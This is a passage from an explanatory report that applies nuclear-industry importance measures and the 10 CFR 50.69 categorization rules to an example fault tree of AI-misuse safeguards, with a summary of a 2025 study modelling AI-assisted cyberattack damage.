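The older US rules are deterministic. Engineers choose a set of accidents that a plant must survive, and any equipment it needs to survive them counts as safety-related, however unlikely the accident. Such equipment gets "special treatment". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) notice *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) describes this as requirements that go beyond normal industrial practice, such as particular tests, documentation and independent oversight. Risk assessments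 later showed that some safety-related equipment matters little for safety and that some equipment not classed as safety-related matters a lot.

Under the 2004 rule, 10 CFR 50.69, an operator may choose to re-sort its equipment by safety significance. The equipment also keeps its older legal label, and combining the two classifications gives four risk-informed safety classes (RISC).

| Class | Older legal status | Safety significance | Special treatment |
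|---|---|---|---|
| RISC-1 | Safety-related | Significant | Continues |
| RISC-2 | Not safety-related | Significant | Continues where it already applied |
| RISC-3 | Safety-related | Low | Gives way to a few general requirements |
| RISC-4 | Not safety-related | Low | Ends, with nothing in its place |

For the two significant classes, operators must also make sure that the equipment performs as well as the risk assessment assumes. Operators can gain most from RISC-3, because this equipment used to have to meet the full set of requirements. The eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components*, the government's online copy of the rule, lists the requirements they can drop, including the formal quality-assurance programme and some inspections and leak tests. They can't remove the equipment, and they must still have "reasonable confidence" that it would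 work in an accident.

The rule grew out of a trial at the South Texas Project, a nuclear plant whose operator got permission in 1997 to relax quality assurance for less significant equipment. The benefit was disappointing because replacement parts still had to meet separate requirements on earthquakes, harsh environments and engineering codes. The operator asked for a much wider exemption in 1999 and received it in 2001. A limited search found no published totals for the equipment plants have reclassified since then or the money they have saved.

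### Scoring the equipment

The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, wrote the usual method, NEI's *10 CFR 50.69 SSC Categorization Guideline* (2005), also known as NEI 00-04. ("SSC" stands for structures, systems and components.) The operator has to classify a whole system at a time, so that it considers everything each component does. For each component, the analyst collects the basic events that represent it. The component is a candidate for the significant classes if any of these is true:

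- The FVs of all its events add up to more than 0.005.
- The highest RAW among its individual failures is above 2.
- The highest RAW among the common-cause events that include it is above 20.

NEI illustrates the test with a valve that has two similar neighbours, B and C.

| Event for valve A | FV | RAW | Common-cause RAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails to open | 0.002 | 1.7 | |
| Fails to stay closed | 0.00002 | 1.1 | |
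| Closed for maintenance | 0.0035 | 1.7 | |
| A, B and C all fail to open | 0.004 | | 54 |
| A and B fail to open | 0.0007 | | 5.6 |
| A and C fail to open | 0.0006 | | 4.9 |
| Whole valve | 0.0108 (sum) | 1.7 (highest) | 54 (highest) |

None of the six events has an FV above the 0.005 threshold, but their sum is more than twice that. Because the scores are added, the company in the earlier example could not bring its classifier below the threshold by splitting the classifier's failure into smaller causes.

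RAW is less protected against splitting a component into several events, because NEI uses the highest score among those events instead of scoring the component as a whole. When the example company changed its model to show the classifier as two filters with four causes of failure each, every cause had a RAW of 1.5, although losing the whole classifier would triple the risk. The common-cause test would help only if the analyst had included an event in which both filters fail together.

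NEI took 0.005 and 2 from "previously accepted values for similar applications" rather than deriving them from an acceptable level of risk. EPRI had suggested the same FV threshold for single components. NEI set the common-cause threshold higher because a common-cause event disables two or more lines of equipment at once. Because the thresholds are conventions, a later step has to check that they don't allow too much risk.

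Discarding unlikely cut sets could also push a score below a threshold. For calculating FV, NEI recommends a truncation limit at least five orders of magnitude below the total. In the example tree, that limit would be about 0.00000001, which is low enough to keep all 1,000 cut sets that looser limits deleted from the 33-event version. Like Weglian, NEI warns against calculating RAW from a list of cut sets that the software has shortened.

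The analyst then repeats the scoring for fires, earthquakes, other external hazards and shutdowns. A plant without a full risk assessment for one of these hazards can use a simpler screening study, but then every component the study relies on to keep the risk low counts as significant. NEI scores the hazards separately because some of the estimates are deliberately pessimistic, and a large pessimistic estimate for one hazard could hide which components matter for the others.

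A weighted average combines the results. Each hazard's weight is its share of core damage frequency (the expected number of accidents per year that damage the reactor core). If a component has an FV of 0.3 for a hazard that contributes 1 percent of that frequency, and an FV of zero for every other hazard, its combined FV is 0.003. An AI company could average the results from separate trees for biological and cyber misuse this way only if it measured both harms in the same unit.

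### Checking the low scores

A low score alone doesn't determine a component's class. To allow for uncertain inputs, the analyst recalculates the scores with all human-error probabilities at their 95th percentile, then with all of them at their 5th, and does the same for common-cause failures. Another calculation assumes that no equipment is out for maintenance. Operators must also do any other studies found necessary in reviews of their own risk assessment.

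The low values matter as much as the high ones, because a large probability in one part of a tree can hide the importance of another part. In the example, the company's safeguards become more important than W when W falls to 0.005. Changing a group of probabilities together also partly covers the case in which they depend on the same unknown. But none of these studies can reveal a missing scenario.

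The defence-in-depth check gives some protection against missing scenarios. For each safety-related component with a low score, the analyst goes through the accidents that the plant must survive, assumes that the component and any identical low-scoring backups have failed, and counts what remains. Frequent accidents require more remaining equipment than rare ones.

| Frequency of the accident | Example | What must remain |
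|---|---|---|
| At least once in 10 years | Reactor trip (sudden shutdown) | Three different lines of equipment, or two systems with backups |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | Relief valve stuck open in a boiling-water reactor | One line of equipment and one system with a backup |
| Once in 100 to 1,000 years | Loss of one safety-related DC power supply | Two different lines of equipment |
| Less than once in 1,000 years | Large loss of coolant | One automatic system with a backup |

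This resembles ranking cut sets by order, except that the required number of barriers depends on how often something challenges them. Because the check doesn't use the importance scores, it can catch a component whose FV is low only because the analyst left out the accident in which it matters. An AI company could copy the idea, but serious attempts at misuse may be far more frequent than any accident in the table. The company would therefore have to decide for itself how many barriers are enough.

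A panel of at least five experts then reviews the results. Its members are mostly the plant's own staff, and together they must cover operations, design engineering, systems engineering, safety analysis and risk assessment. They consider, for example, whether emergency procedures rely on a component as the only way to carry out a necessary action. They aim for consensus, but a simple majority is enough.

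The panel can always move a component up to a significant class. It can't move one down if the component was rated significant on its scores for the plant's internal failures, in a screening study or in the defence-in-depth check. It may move one down if only a sensitivity study, or only a full risk assessment of another hazard, flagged it. Several checks can therefore catch an error that makes a component look unimportant, while an error that makes one look significant usually stands and costs the operator money.

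### Testing the changes together

An importance score measures the effect of a single component, but an operator may relax the requirements for hundreds of them. The analyst therefore multiplies the failure probabilities of all the low-significance components at once, for instance by 3 to 5, and compares the increase in risk with the absolute limits in the NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174. If the increase is too large, the operator may have to lower the conventional FV threshold, perhaps to 0.0025, and classify the components again.

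NEI considers it very unlikely that so many components would deteriorate together, because the operator would notice the extra failures and correct the cause. That argument depends on monitoring. Operators must review their classifications at least once every two refuelling outages. If a group of similar components fails more than twice as often as expected, operators must investigate so that they can act before failures become three to five times as common.

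The NRC staff endorsed the guideline for trial use in Regulatory Guide 1.201 (2006), but doubted that the doubling rule would be practical for components that rarely fail. A simple calculation supports their doubt. If a group of components is expected to average 0.2 failures between reviews and its failure rate triples, there is still a 55 percent chance that the operator sees no failures in that period.

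A review may also change the importance scores, in which case NEI advises operators to multiply FV, or RAW minus 1, by the total risk before reclassifying anything. This would prevent the mistake in Laitonen and Niemelä's water line example, where an unchanged pipe seemed to become far more important after the line was improved. The pipe's FV multiplied by the total risk is about 0.00001 both before and after the improvement, so the pipe would stay in its class.

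### Objections from advisers and staff

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had already criticised importance measures in a 2000 letter, discussed a draft of the rule in December 2001. In the transcript (NRC, *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards 488th Meeting*, 2001), committee member Thomas Kress objects that RAW and FV are both ratios, so a fixed threshold represents different amounts of risk at different plants. Mike Cheok of the NRC staff gave an example. At a plant with a core damage frequency of one in 10,000 per year, an event with a RAW of 2 can add another one in 10,000. At a plant with a frequency of one in a million, the same RAW adds only one in a million.

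The example tree has the same problem. When the misuser's chance of carrying out the remaining work (K) rises from 0.1 to 0.8, the RAW of monitoring stays at 1.2, well below the threshold. But the added harm from losing monitoring rises from 0.0003 to 0.0023 per attempt. Cheok replied to Kress that the rule also limits the total increase in risk, and agreed that suitable thresholds could differ from plant to plant. George Apostolakis, the committee's chairman, saw the opposite danger for operators, that a fixed threshold might keep requirements in place where relaxing them would add very little risk.

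Apostolakis also wanted the rule to require an uncertainty analysis. Single best guesses of unclear origin could put components in the wrong class, whereas the means of proper distributions gave fairly good results. Cheok thought that incompleteness caused more error than uncertain probabilities did, and that a well-structured panel was the way to deal with incompleteness.

Another member, Stephen Rosen, worried about components near a threshold. A component with a RAW of 1.9 might go into a low class and then reach 2.1 at the next update. Rosen had seen this happen to a few components, and the staff had to review all the work they had done on those components since the original classification. A cautious panel would therefore put borderline components in the higher class. An AI company would have more borderline cases if its probabilities changed with every new model.

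The committee's vice chairman, Mario Bonaca, objected that the scores cover only core damage and large releases of radioactivity, so equipment that prevents smaller but more frequent harm can look unimportant. The NRC staff answered that the defence-in-depth review should identify such equipment. The choice of top event has the same effect in an AI fault tree. If the top event is a mass-casualty attack, a safeguard that does little against such attacks may look unimportant even if it prevents a great deal of fraud.

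In its 2006 guide, the NRC staff also warned that a single cause could make several systems fail. If a plant bought the same cheaper valve for three systems, for example, one defect could disable all three. Risk assessments typically leave out common-cause failures across systems, so multiplying the failure probabilities they do include can't show whether such failures have become more likely. The staff instead relies on monitoring and prompt repairs, and insists that operators follow every step of the guideline.

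### The 2025 dispute over pipes

A more recent disagreement concerns how to classify pipes and other parts that hold pressure. Under the methods the NRC had already approved, a part is significant if a break would lead to core damage with a probability above one in 10,000, regardless of how often the part breaks. EPRI proposed new criteria that also account for how often breaks occur.

NRC staff audited the proposal and found parts that exceeded this one-in-10,000 line but could still be classed as low under the new criteria, because each added less than one in a million per year to the chance of core damage. A part could rank low even if its failure was certain to cause core damage, as long as it failed rarely enough. EPRI's *Submittal of Responses to the US NRC's Request for Additional Information* (2025) records that the staff called the new thresholds "insufficiently justified".

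EPRI withdrew two of the criteria and revised a third. Under the revised criterion, a part is significant if its failure would lead to core damage with a probability above one in 100, which is still a hundred times looser than the older threshold. EPRI argues that risk depends on frequency as well as consequence, and that ignoring frequency wastes effort on parts that almost never break.

The two sides differ much as RAW and FV do. The older methods measure how severe the consequences would be if a part failed, while the part's contribution to core damage also depends on how often it fails. The example company would face this choice with the improved classifier described earlier, which has a low FV but a high RAW. The company has good reason to keep a separate limit on consequences, because a low estimated failure rate would otherwise justify relaxing the tests that keep the rate low.

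### The rule in 2026

The government's online copy of 50.69, current to July 8, 2026, lists no amendment after 2004, so the text has apparently not changed since then. The rules around it may soon change, because on July 1 the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of reactor licensing. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the proposal as a bundle of 17 measures.

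The package apparently does not change 50.69 but would extend its approach. One measure would let operators use risk assessments to show that a plant change doesn't need the NRC's advance approval. Another would offer some applicants an alternative quality-assurance system that scales requirements to the risk significance of the equipment. Both would give risk calculations more influence, so errors in them would have more serious consequences.

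The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In October the agency finalised a narrower rule on reusing test data from government reactor programmes. gHale (2026) reported in *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* that this was the first major change to the agency's reactor regulations under the executive order behind the overhaul.

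In November the NRC announced a rule that focuses the advisory committee's reviews on novel and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). If the NRC came to treat classification methods as routine, objections like those of 2001 might receive less attention.

### Applying the thresholds to the example tree

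As an exercise, the table applies the two main thresholds to the example's original probabilities.

| Basic event | FV | Above 0.005? | RAW | Above 2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: misuser gets an unprotected model | 0.77 | Yes | 15.6 | Yes |
| K: misuser carries out the remaining work | 1 | Yes | 10 | Yes |
| S: supplier screening fails | 1 | Yes | 5 | Yes |
| C: classifier fails to block | 0.22 | Yes | 3.0 | Yes |
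| R: model fails to refuse | 0.22 | Yes | 1.5 | No |
| M: monitoring fails to act in time | 0.22 | Yes | 1.2 | No |

All six events pass the FV test, while R and M fail the RAW test. Since passing either test is enough, all six count as significant, and the company learns nothing about where it could save effort.

One reason is the size of the tree. A reactor has thousands of components and many ways to reach core damage, so most components contribute well under half a percent of the risk. In a tree with only two minimal cut sets, an event would rarely contribute so little. The company's three safeguards would fall below an FV of 0.005 only if they all failed together in fewer than one attempt in about 3,800, compared with one in 67 now.

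The RAW threshold suits equipment that rarely fails. By the earlier formula, RAW = 1 + FV × (1/p − 1), so a RAW above 2 requires

FV > p / (1 − p).

A valve that fails once in a thousand times needs an FV of only 0.001 to pass the RAW test, so this test can catch reliable equipment that the FV test misses. The two tests are equally strict at a failure probability of about one in 200. Above that, any event that passes the RAW test also passes the FV test. Every event in the example has a probability of at least 0.05, so the RAW test catches no events that the FV test misses.

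The company's safeguards can't reach the common-cause threshold of 20 either, because losing all three together has a RAW of only 15.6. The joint test also can't be applied here, since tripling monitoring's failure probability of 0.5 gives 1.5, and a probability can't exceed 1.

### What AI companies would need first

The nuclear thresholds rest on decades of operating experience. By 2005, US reactors had run for more than 2,700 reactor-years and reactors worldwide for more than 10,000, which gave analysts failure records for the same kinds of pumps and valves. An AI company can test its refusals and its classifier thousands of times, but it has no comparable record of real misusers, whose behaviour determines K and W and may differ from that of its testers.

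A reactor's design also changes slowly enough for a classification to stay valid from one review to the next. AI safeguards can change within weeks, as they did during SecureBio's tests. A company would have to repeat the classification for each new model, and probably whenever a rival released an open model.

Reactor operators also share a measure of risk, core damage frequency, and a regulator's limits on how much a change may add to it. AI companies have no agreed equivalent. In the example, a RAW of 2 means an extra 0.0013 harms per serious attempt. That would raise the annual chance of harm from 0.13 to 0.26 percent with one attempt a year, and from 12 to 23 percent with a hundred. Nobody has settled which harms to count, or whether to set the limit per attempt, per year or per model.

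The expert panel works partly because of its legal position. An operator picks the members, but federal rules specify their expertise, and the NRC must approve the classification process before the operator can drop any requirements. The European Code of Practice, by contrast, lets companies choose their risk-modelling method. A company could set up a similar panel voluntarily, but it could also overrule the panel or change the thresholds when the results were inconvenient.

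If a regulator did set an absolute limit, RAW thresholds could be calculated from it. Suppose a safeguard counts as significant if losing it would add more than 0.0005 to the probability of harm per attempt. In the original example, this limit corresponds to a RAW of about 1.4, so the refusals are significant but monitoring isn't. If K then rises to 0.8, the same limit corresponds to a RAW of only 1.05, and monitoring becomes significant too.

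## The importance of changing several safeguards at once

Nuclear operators test all their relaxed requirements together because an importance score describes only one change at a time. An AI company that improves several safeguards in the same year has the same problem. In the example tree, halving the rate at which the model fails to refuse (R) lowers the probability of harm by 11.1 percent, and so does halving the classifier's failure rate (C). Doing both lowers it by 16.6 percent, which is less than the 22.2 percent sum of the two separate effects.

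The difference arises because the sum double-counts attempts that either improvement alone would have stopped. The double counting is worse with three safeguards. Halving R, C and the monitoring failure rate (M) would lower the risk by 19.4 percent, whereas adding their separate effects gives 33.3 percent. Even if all three safeguards were perfect, the risk would fall by only 22.2 percent, because some misusers get a comparable model without safeguards (W).

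The sum of the separate effects can also be too low. Halving W lowers the risk by 38.3 percent, so the separate effects of halving W and C add up to 49.4 percent. Halving both at once lowers the risk by 49.7 percent, because a better classifier helps slightly more when fewer misusers can go around it.

### Joint importance

Birnbaum importance is the rate at which the probability of harm changes with one event's probability. Joint importance, J, is the rate at which that rate changes with a second event's probability. In mathematical terms, it is a second derivative. The example tree's probability of harm is

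P = S × K × (W + RCM − W × RCM),

so the two joint importances are

J(R, C) = S × K × (1 − W) × M = 0.0095

J(W, C) = −S × K × R × M = −0.003.

*The Reliability Importance of Components and Prime Implicants* (Borgonovo, 2012) traces the measure to papers by Hong and Lie in 1993 and Armstrong in 1995. Armstrong proved that an analyst can also find it without calculus, from four runs of the model. The analyst takes the probability of harm with both events certain, subtracts the two probabilities with one event certain and the other impossible, and adds the probability with both impossible. For R and C, this gives 0.0105 − 0.001 − 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.0095.

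If the company lowers R by r and C by c, the probability of harm falls by

B(R) × r + B(C) × c − J(R, C) × r × c,

where B is Birnbaum importance. Halving both means r = 0.15 and c = 0.05, so the fall is 0.0001425 + 0.0001425 − 0.00007125 = 0.00021375, or 16.6 percent of the original risk. The last term is the overlap.

When J is calculated from failure probabilities, a positive value means two improvements are substitutes, because each is worth less once the other is in place. A negative value means they are complements. R and C are therefore substitutes, and W and C are complements.

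Many engineering papers use the opposite sign. Eryilmaz, Coolen and Coolen-Maturi (2017), in *Marginal and joint reliability importance based on survival signature*, work with the probabilities that components and the system function, so a positive value means that the components are complements. Switching from probabilities of functioning to probabilities of failure reverses the sign of the change in the system's probability and of the changes in both components' probabilities. These three reversals give the opposite sign. Birnbaum importance involves only two reversals, so its sign stays the same.

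Borgonovo describes a positive J between failures as failures that reinforce each other. This means the same thing as calling the safeguards substitutes, but it can confuse readers because it sounds like the opposite. Losing the classifier does more damage when the refusals are weak, and for the same reason, improving the classifier does less good when the refusals are strong.

The joint importance (J) of two events measures only how they interact, not how much they matter together. W and C have a J close to zero, yet halving both prevents about half the harm.

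The rare-event approximation hides complements altogether. Borgonovo proves that it gives two events a joint importance of zero if no minimal cut set contains both, and W and C never appear in the same one. With the example's original numbers, the error is only 0.3 percentage points. In the earlier version with higher probabilities (W at 0.5, R at 0.9, C at 0.8 and M at 0.9), halving W lowers the risk by 10.7 percent and halving C lowers it by 19.7 percent, but halving both lowers it by 40.2 percent. If a regulator halved W and a company halved C, the risk would fall by about a third more than the sum of their separate estimates.

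### Differential importance

For small changes, interactions hardly matter, and it is possible to define a score that adds up. Borgonovo and Apostolakis (2001), in *A new importance measure for risk-informed decision making*, introduced the differential importance measure (DIM) to evaluate proposals that affect several basic events. An event's DIM is its share of the total change in risk:

DIM(i) = B(i) × dp(i) / [sum of B(j) × dp(j) over all events j],

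where dp is a small change in an event's probability.

To see why these shares add up, shrink every change to a tenth of its size. Each term of the form B × dp also shrinks to a tenth, but the interaction between two events, J × dp × dp, shrinks to a hundredth. As the changes get smaller, the interactions become negligible, and the total change in risk, dP, is just the sum of the single terms. R and C together then contribute B(R) × dR + B(C) × dC. Dividing by dP gives

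DIM(R and C) = DIM(R) + DIM(C).

The same argument works for any group, and the DIMs of all the events add up to 1.

The analyst still has to decide how large each change is relative to the others. The table shows the example tree's results for the two usual choices.

| Basic event | Equal absolute changes | Equal proportional changes |
|---|---|---|
| W: misuser gets an unprotected model | 45% | 22% |
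| K: misuser carries out the remaining work | 30% | 29% |
| S: supplier screening fails | 15% | 29% |
| C: classifier fails to block | 7% | 6.5% |
| R: model fails to refuse | 2% | 6.5% |
| M: monitoring fails to act in time | 1% | 6.5% |

As Borgonovo shows, the first column always ranks events in the same order as Birnbaum importance, and the second in the same order as criticality importance. DIM therefore adds nothing to a ranking of single events. But the company can add the DIM values of its three safeguards, which gives 10 percent of the total for equal absolute changes and 19 percent for equal proportional ones.

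Borgonovo also points out that equal absolute changes make no sense for quantities with different units. A company that wants to compare its failure rates with the number of serious attempts per year, which it could lower by deterring misusers, therefore has to use proportional changes. Cutting attempts by 1 percent cuts expected harms by 1 percent, the same benefit as lowering S or K by 1 percent.

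DIM still depends on how finely the analyst draws the tree. If an analyst divides K into two equally likely steps that must both succeed, a 1 percent cut in each lowers K by about 2 percent. For equal proportional changes, the two steps together then have a DIM of 45 percent, compared with 29 percent for K before the split.

### When the changes are large

Safeguard improvements are often too large for DIM. If the company cuts R and C by the same percentage, the share of the summed separate effects that is double counted is half that percentage. This overlap is a negligible 0.5 percent for cuts of 1 percent, but it grows to 5 percent for cuts of 10 percent and 25 percent for cuts of 50 percent.

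Borgonovo and Smith (2012), in *A Study of Interactions in the Risk Assessment of Complex Engineering Systems*, define the interaction threshold as the size of change at which interactions start to matter. Below it, a manager can safely look at one change at a time. The threshold can be low. Borgonovo analyses a system that fails only if three components all fail, with probabilities of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.3. If each probability rises by just 0.001, the three separate effects account for only 96.5 percent of the increase in risk, and interactions account for the rest.

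The change in P can be calculated exactly because each event's probability enters the formula for P only to the first power. The change is therefore a finite sum of single effects, interactions between pairs, groups of three, and so on. But the number of terms grows quickly with the number of inputs, and Borgonovo and Smith note that a model with more than 20 inputs has over a million possible interactions.

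Total-order importance measures a change's own effect together with all its interactions with the other changes, without listing those interactions. The analyst makes all the changes, then undoes one and sees how much of the benefit disappears. This takes only one extra run of the model per event.

If a regulator halves W while the company halves R, C and M, the probability of harm falls by 58.2 percent, from 0.001285 to 0.000537. The table gives each change's effect as a percentage of the original risk.

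| Change | Effect if made alone | Effect if made last |
|---|---|---|
| Halve W | 38.3% | 38.8% |
| Halve R | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Halve C | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Halve M | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| Sum | 71.6% | 47.4% |

The right-hand column shows the total effect. Dividing it by the full reduction of 58.2 percent gives the total-order importance, which is 67 percent for W and 5 percent for each company safeguard. These scores don't add up to 100 percent, so they can't replace DIM as shares of a whole. They measure how much of the full reduction the company would lose if one planned change didn't happen. Without the monitoring upgrade, the overall reduction would be only 2.8 percentage points smaller, although the upgrade by itself would give a reduction of 11.1 points.

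Borgonovo and Smith applied these measures to a risk model of a NASA lunar mission and found that managers who ignored interactions could focus on the wrong components. *Total Order Reliability in PSA* (Borgonovo and Smith, 2010) extended total-order importance to groups of events and whole systems. Grouping helps in the example, where the company's three improvements together lower the risk by 19.4 percent if made without the change to W and by 19.9 percent if made after it. Nearly all the interaction is among the company's own safeguards, so the company and the regulator can add their results with little error, provided that the company first calculates the combined effect of its three improvements.

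### Shapley attribution

The company and the regulator might want to divide the credit for the total reduction of 58.2 percent among the four changes. Neither column of the table adds up to that figure. Shapley values, which come from game theory, always add up to the total. To calculate them, the analyst goes through every order in which the changes could be made, records how much each change adds to the reduction in each order, and takes the average for each change.

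If the company halves only R and C, whichever it halves first lowers the risk by 11.1 percent and the second lowers it by a further 5.5 percent. Each therefore gets the average, 8.3 percent, and the two add up to 16.6 percent. The four changes in the table can be made in 24 orders, and averaging over them gives 38.6 percent to W and 6.5 percent to each company safeguard, for a total of 58.2 percent.

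*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) lists four conditions that only this method satisfies:

- The scores add up to the total.
- Two changes that would add the same amount to every combination of the others get the same score.
- A change that never adds anything gets zero.
- If the analyst adds two results together, such as the reductions in two different harms, each change's scores add up too.

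These are reasonable rules for dividing credit, but they don't show a company what to do next. If it has already halved R, halving C will lower the original risk by another 5.5 percentage points, not by C's Shapley value of 8.3. The number of orders also grows quickly with the number of changes, reaching more than 3.6 million for ten changes.

### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses Shapley values to study where AI helps attackers. Each of its nine models estimates the yearly economic damage from one kind of cyberattack, first without AI and then with it. The paper classifies attackers on a scale from OC1, for hobbyists, to OC5, for the most capable state operations.

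| Attacker | Attack | Chance of success with 2025 AI | Total damage with 2025 AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing | Rises | Rises most |
| OC2 | Data theft using purchased passwords | Does not rise | Rises |
| OC2 | Stealing passwords to sell | Rises | Rises |
| OC3 | Overloading an online service | Rises | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a small company | Rises | Rises |
| OC3 | Ransomware against a large company | Rises | Falls |
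| OC4 | Sabotage of a small infrastructure site | Rises | Rises |
| OC4 | Sabotage of a large infrastructure site | Rises | Rises |
| OC5 | Espionage | Does not rise | Falls |

Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage per success. An attempt succeeds only if every step in a chain succeeds. The researchers took these steps from the 14 "tactics" in the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and treated each as either succeeding or failing.

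To estimate AI's effect, they linked the factors to two sets of hacking tests with 40 tasks each. Cybench uses challenges from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The 2025 level reflects the best results at the time, which were 55 percent of tasks on Cybench and 12.5 percent on BountyBench. The "saturated" level assumes an AI that can do every task. Estimated damage was significantly higher at the saturated level than at the 2025 level.

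The researchers invited 43 cybersecurity experts to give estimates, and nine accepted. These nine worked on only one model, ransomware against a small company, in a two-round Delphi study. That model alone required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. For the other eight models, the researchers used the five specialists described earlier, simulated by Claude Sonnet 4.5. One human expert then looked for implausible values.

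On the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 percent of the human experts' on average, and never more than 15 percent away. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 percent lower. The human experts also expected a much larger increase in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the other eight models may therefore underestimate AI's effect.

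### Why they used the logarithm of risk

As an invented example, suppose AI doubles the number of attackers, leaves the attempts per attacker unchanged, triples the chance of success and raises the damage per success by half. The total damage is then 2 × 1 × 3 × 1.5 = 9 times the baseline.

The effect of doubling the number of attackers depends on when it happens. If it comes first, it adds one unit of baseline damage. If it comes last, it raises the damage from 4.5 to 9 units, so it adds 4.5. Shapley values would normally average over all such orders. But the logarithm of a product is the sum of the factors' logarithms, and doubling the number of attackers adds log 2 to that sum whenever it happens. The average over all orders is therefore log 2 as well. Each factor's Shapley value is the logarithm of its own gain, or

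log(value with AI / value without AI).

In the invented example, the chance of success gets 50 percent of the credit, the number of attackers gets 32 percent, the damage per success gets 18 percent, and the number of attempts per attacker gets none.

This shortcut works only if the factors multiply the whole risk. In the example tree, halving S lowers the natural logarithm of the risk by 0.69 whatever the order of the changes. Halving R lowers it by 0.118 if R is halved first, but by only 0.064 if the company has already halved C, because the risk through W remains. An analyst who used the logarithm for the company's safeguards would still have to average over the orders.

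Murray and colleagues convert the scores to percentages by dividing each by the sum of their absolute values. This makes scenarios easy to compare but hides how much the risk changed. If one factor doubles and another halves, their scores are 50 and −50 percent even though the total damage is unchanged. A scenario in which damage rises slightly can have the same percentages as one in which it rises tenfold.

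### What helped the attackers

None of the four main factors was consistently the largest contributor across the models. A factor that accounted for much of the increase in one scenario could have little effect, or a negative score, in another. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. When explaining their estimates, the simulated experts mentioned a higher risk of police detection and a lack of infrastructure for more attacks.

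The researchers also divided the change in the chance of success among the attack tactics. In their summary, they list three that AI helps most: running malicious code ("execution"), causing the final damage ("impact") and getting into the network ("initial access"). In the detailed results, they add moving between computers ("lateral movement") and gaining extra access rights ("privilege escalation"). Even for these tactics, the scores varied widely between scenarios. Initial access was among the most important at the 2025 level in many models, but had a negative score in some.

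A negative score means that a factor's average estimate was lower with AI than without it. In the espionage model at the 2025 level, all four main factors had negative scores. The researchers suspect two causes. The simulated experts sometimes argued that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. They also tended to give narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline estimates, which can lower an average even when the best guess rises.

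For example, suppose the baseline damage per attack is most likely $1 million, but could be anywhere from $0.5 million to $13.5 million. For quantities like this, the researchers use a distribution whose mean is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) / 6,

which gives $3 million. If a simulated expert then says that damage with AI is most likely $1.5 million, with a range from $1 million to $2 million, the mean is $1.5 million. The most likely damage has risen by half, but the mean has halved, so the factor gets a negative score. The negative scores may therefore say more about how the simulated experts express uncertainty than about AI's effect on attacks.

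Murray and colleagues also calculated Borgonovo's delta, described earlier, to see which factor contributed most to the uncertainty in total damage. Again no factor dominated. All four contributed to similar degrees, and knowing any one of them would leave much of the uncertainty. The uncertainty generally grew with the AI's ability. The human experts thought extreme outcomes were more likely at higher levels of ability, but the simulated experts' estimates showed no clear pattern.

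The volume of attacks rose most for phishing and for data theft with purchased passwords, and fell for espionage at the 2025 level. The researchers had paired small and large targets to test whether AI would let attackers take on better-defended victims. More ransomware attackers targeted small companies, while the number targeting large ones barely changed. For infrastructure, AI attracted relatively more attackers to large sites, but successful attacks increased less there than at small sites.

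### From attackers' gains to safeguards

The 2025 capability level is out of date. It describes an AI that fails almost half of Cybench's tasks and is far less capable than the models that broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in the tests described earlier. The saturated results are probably a better guide to current systems, although they rest on judgments made in 2025 about an AI that nobody had yet seen. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and regard them mainly as a demonstration of the method.

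Even with more recent estimates, the scores wouldn't rank safeguards, because they show where AI increased the risk, which may not be the best place to reduce it. In the earlier case where better AI raises K from 0.1 to 0.8, the scores attribute the whole eightfold increase in risk to K. Yet halving the failure rate of supplier screening would prevent exactly as much harm as halving K. Likewise, in the cyberattack models, halving any of the four factors halves the total damage. Which factor defenders should work on depends on what they can change and how much it would cost.

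In the models, attackers also have unrestricted access to the AI's abilities, so refusals, classifiers and account monitoring aren't included. The researchers left these safeguards out because determined attackers could still get around them, but they suggest adding the probability of gaining access as another factor. That factor should multiply only the damage AI adds, since attackers without AI would still cause the baseline damage. In the invented case where AI makes damage nine times as high, safeguards that stop half of the attackers from using it would lower the total to five times the baseline (1 + 0.5 × 8). The total would then no longer be a simple product, so the logarithm would no longer give each factor a score that doesn't depend on the order.

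Murray and colleagues also leave out how defenders might respond, because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster. If defenders used AI to find and fix flaws, the chance of a successful attack could fall even as attackers' abilities improved. An analyst would need to estimate both effects before using the models to compare defences.

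## Choosing safeguards under a budget

An importance measure shows how much an event affects the probability of harm, but not how far anyone can change the event or what the change would cost. In the example tree, the misuser's remaining work (K) has the highest possible FV, 1, but an AI company can do little to make that work harder. The company may do better to spend its money on a lower-scoring safeguard that it can improve cheaply.

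One correction is to divide by cost. The risk reduction per unit of cost is

B × (cut in the event's probability) / cost,

where B is the event's Birnbaum importance. Suppose a company and a regulator have a joint budget of 4 units, and each proposal would halve one probability. The costs are invented, like the tree itself.

| Proposal | Cost | Reduction in risk | Reduction per unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
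| Halve the failure rate of refusals (R), the classifier (C) or monitoring (M) | 1 each | 11.1% each | 11.1% |
| Halve misusers' access to an unprotected model (W) | 4 | 38.3% | 9.6% |

Anyone who buys from the top of this list will choose R, C and M, which together cost 3 units and lower the probability of harm by 19.4 percent. The fourth unit goes unspent because W costs 4. Spending the whole budget on W would have lowered the probability of harm by 38.3 percent, nearly twice as much.

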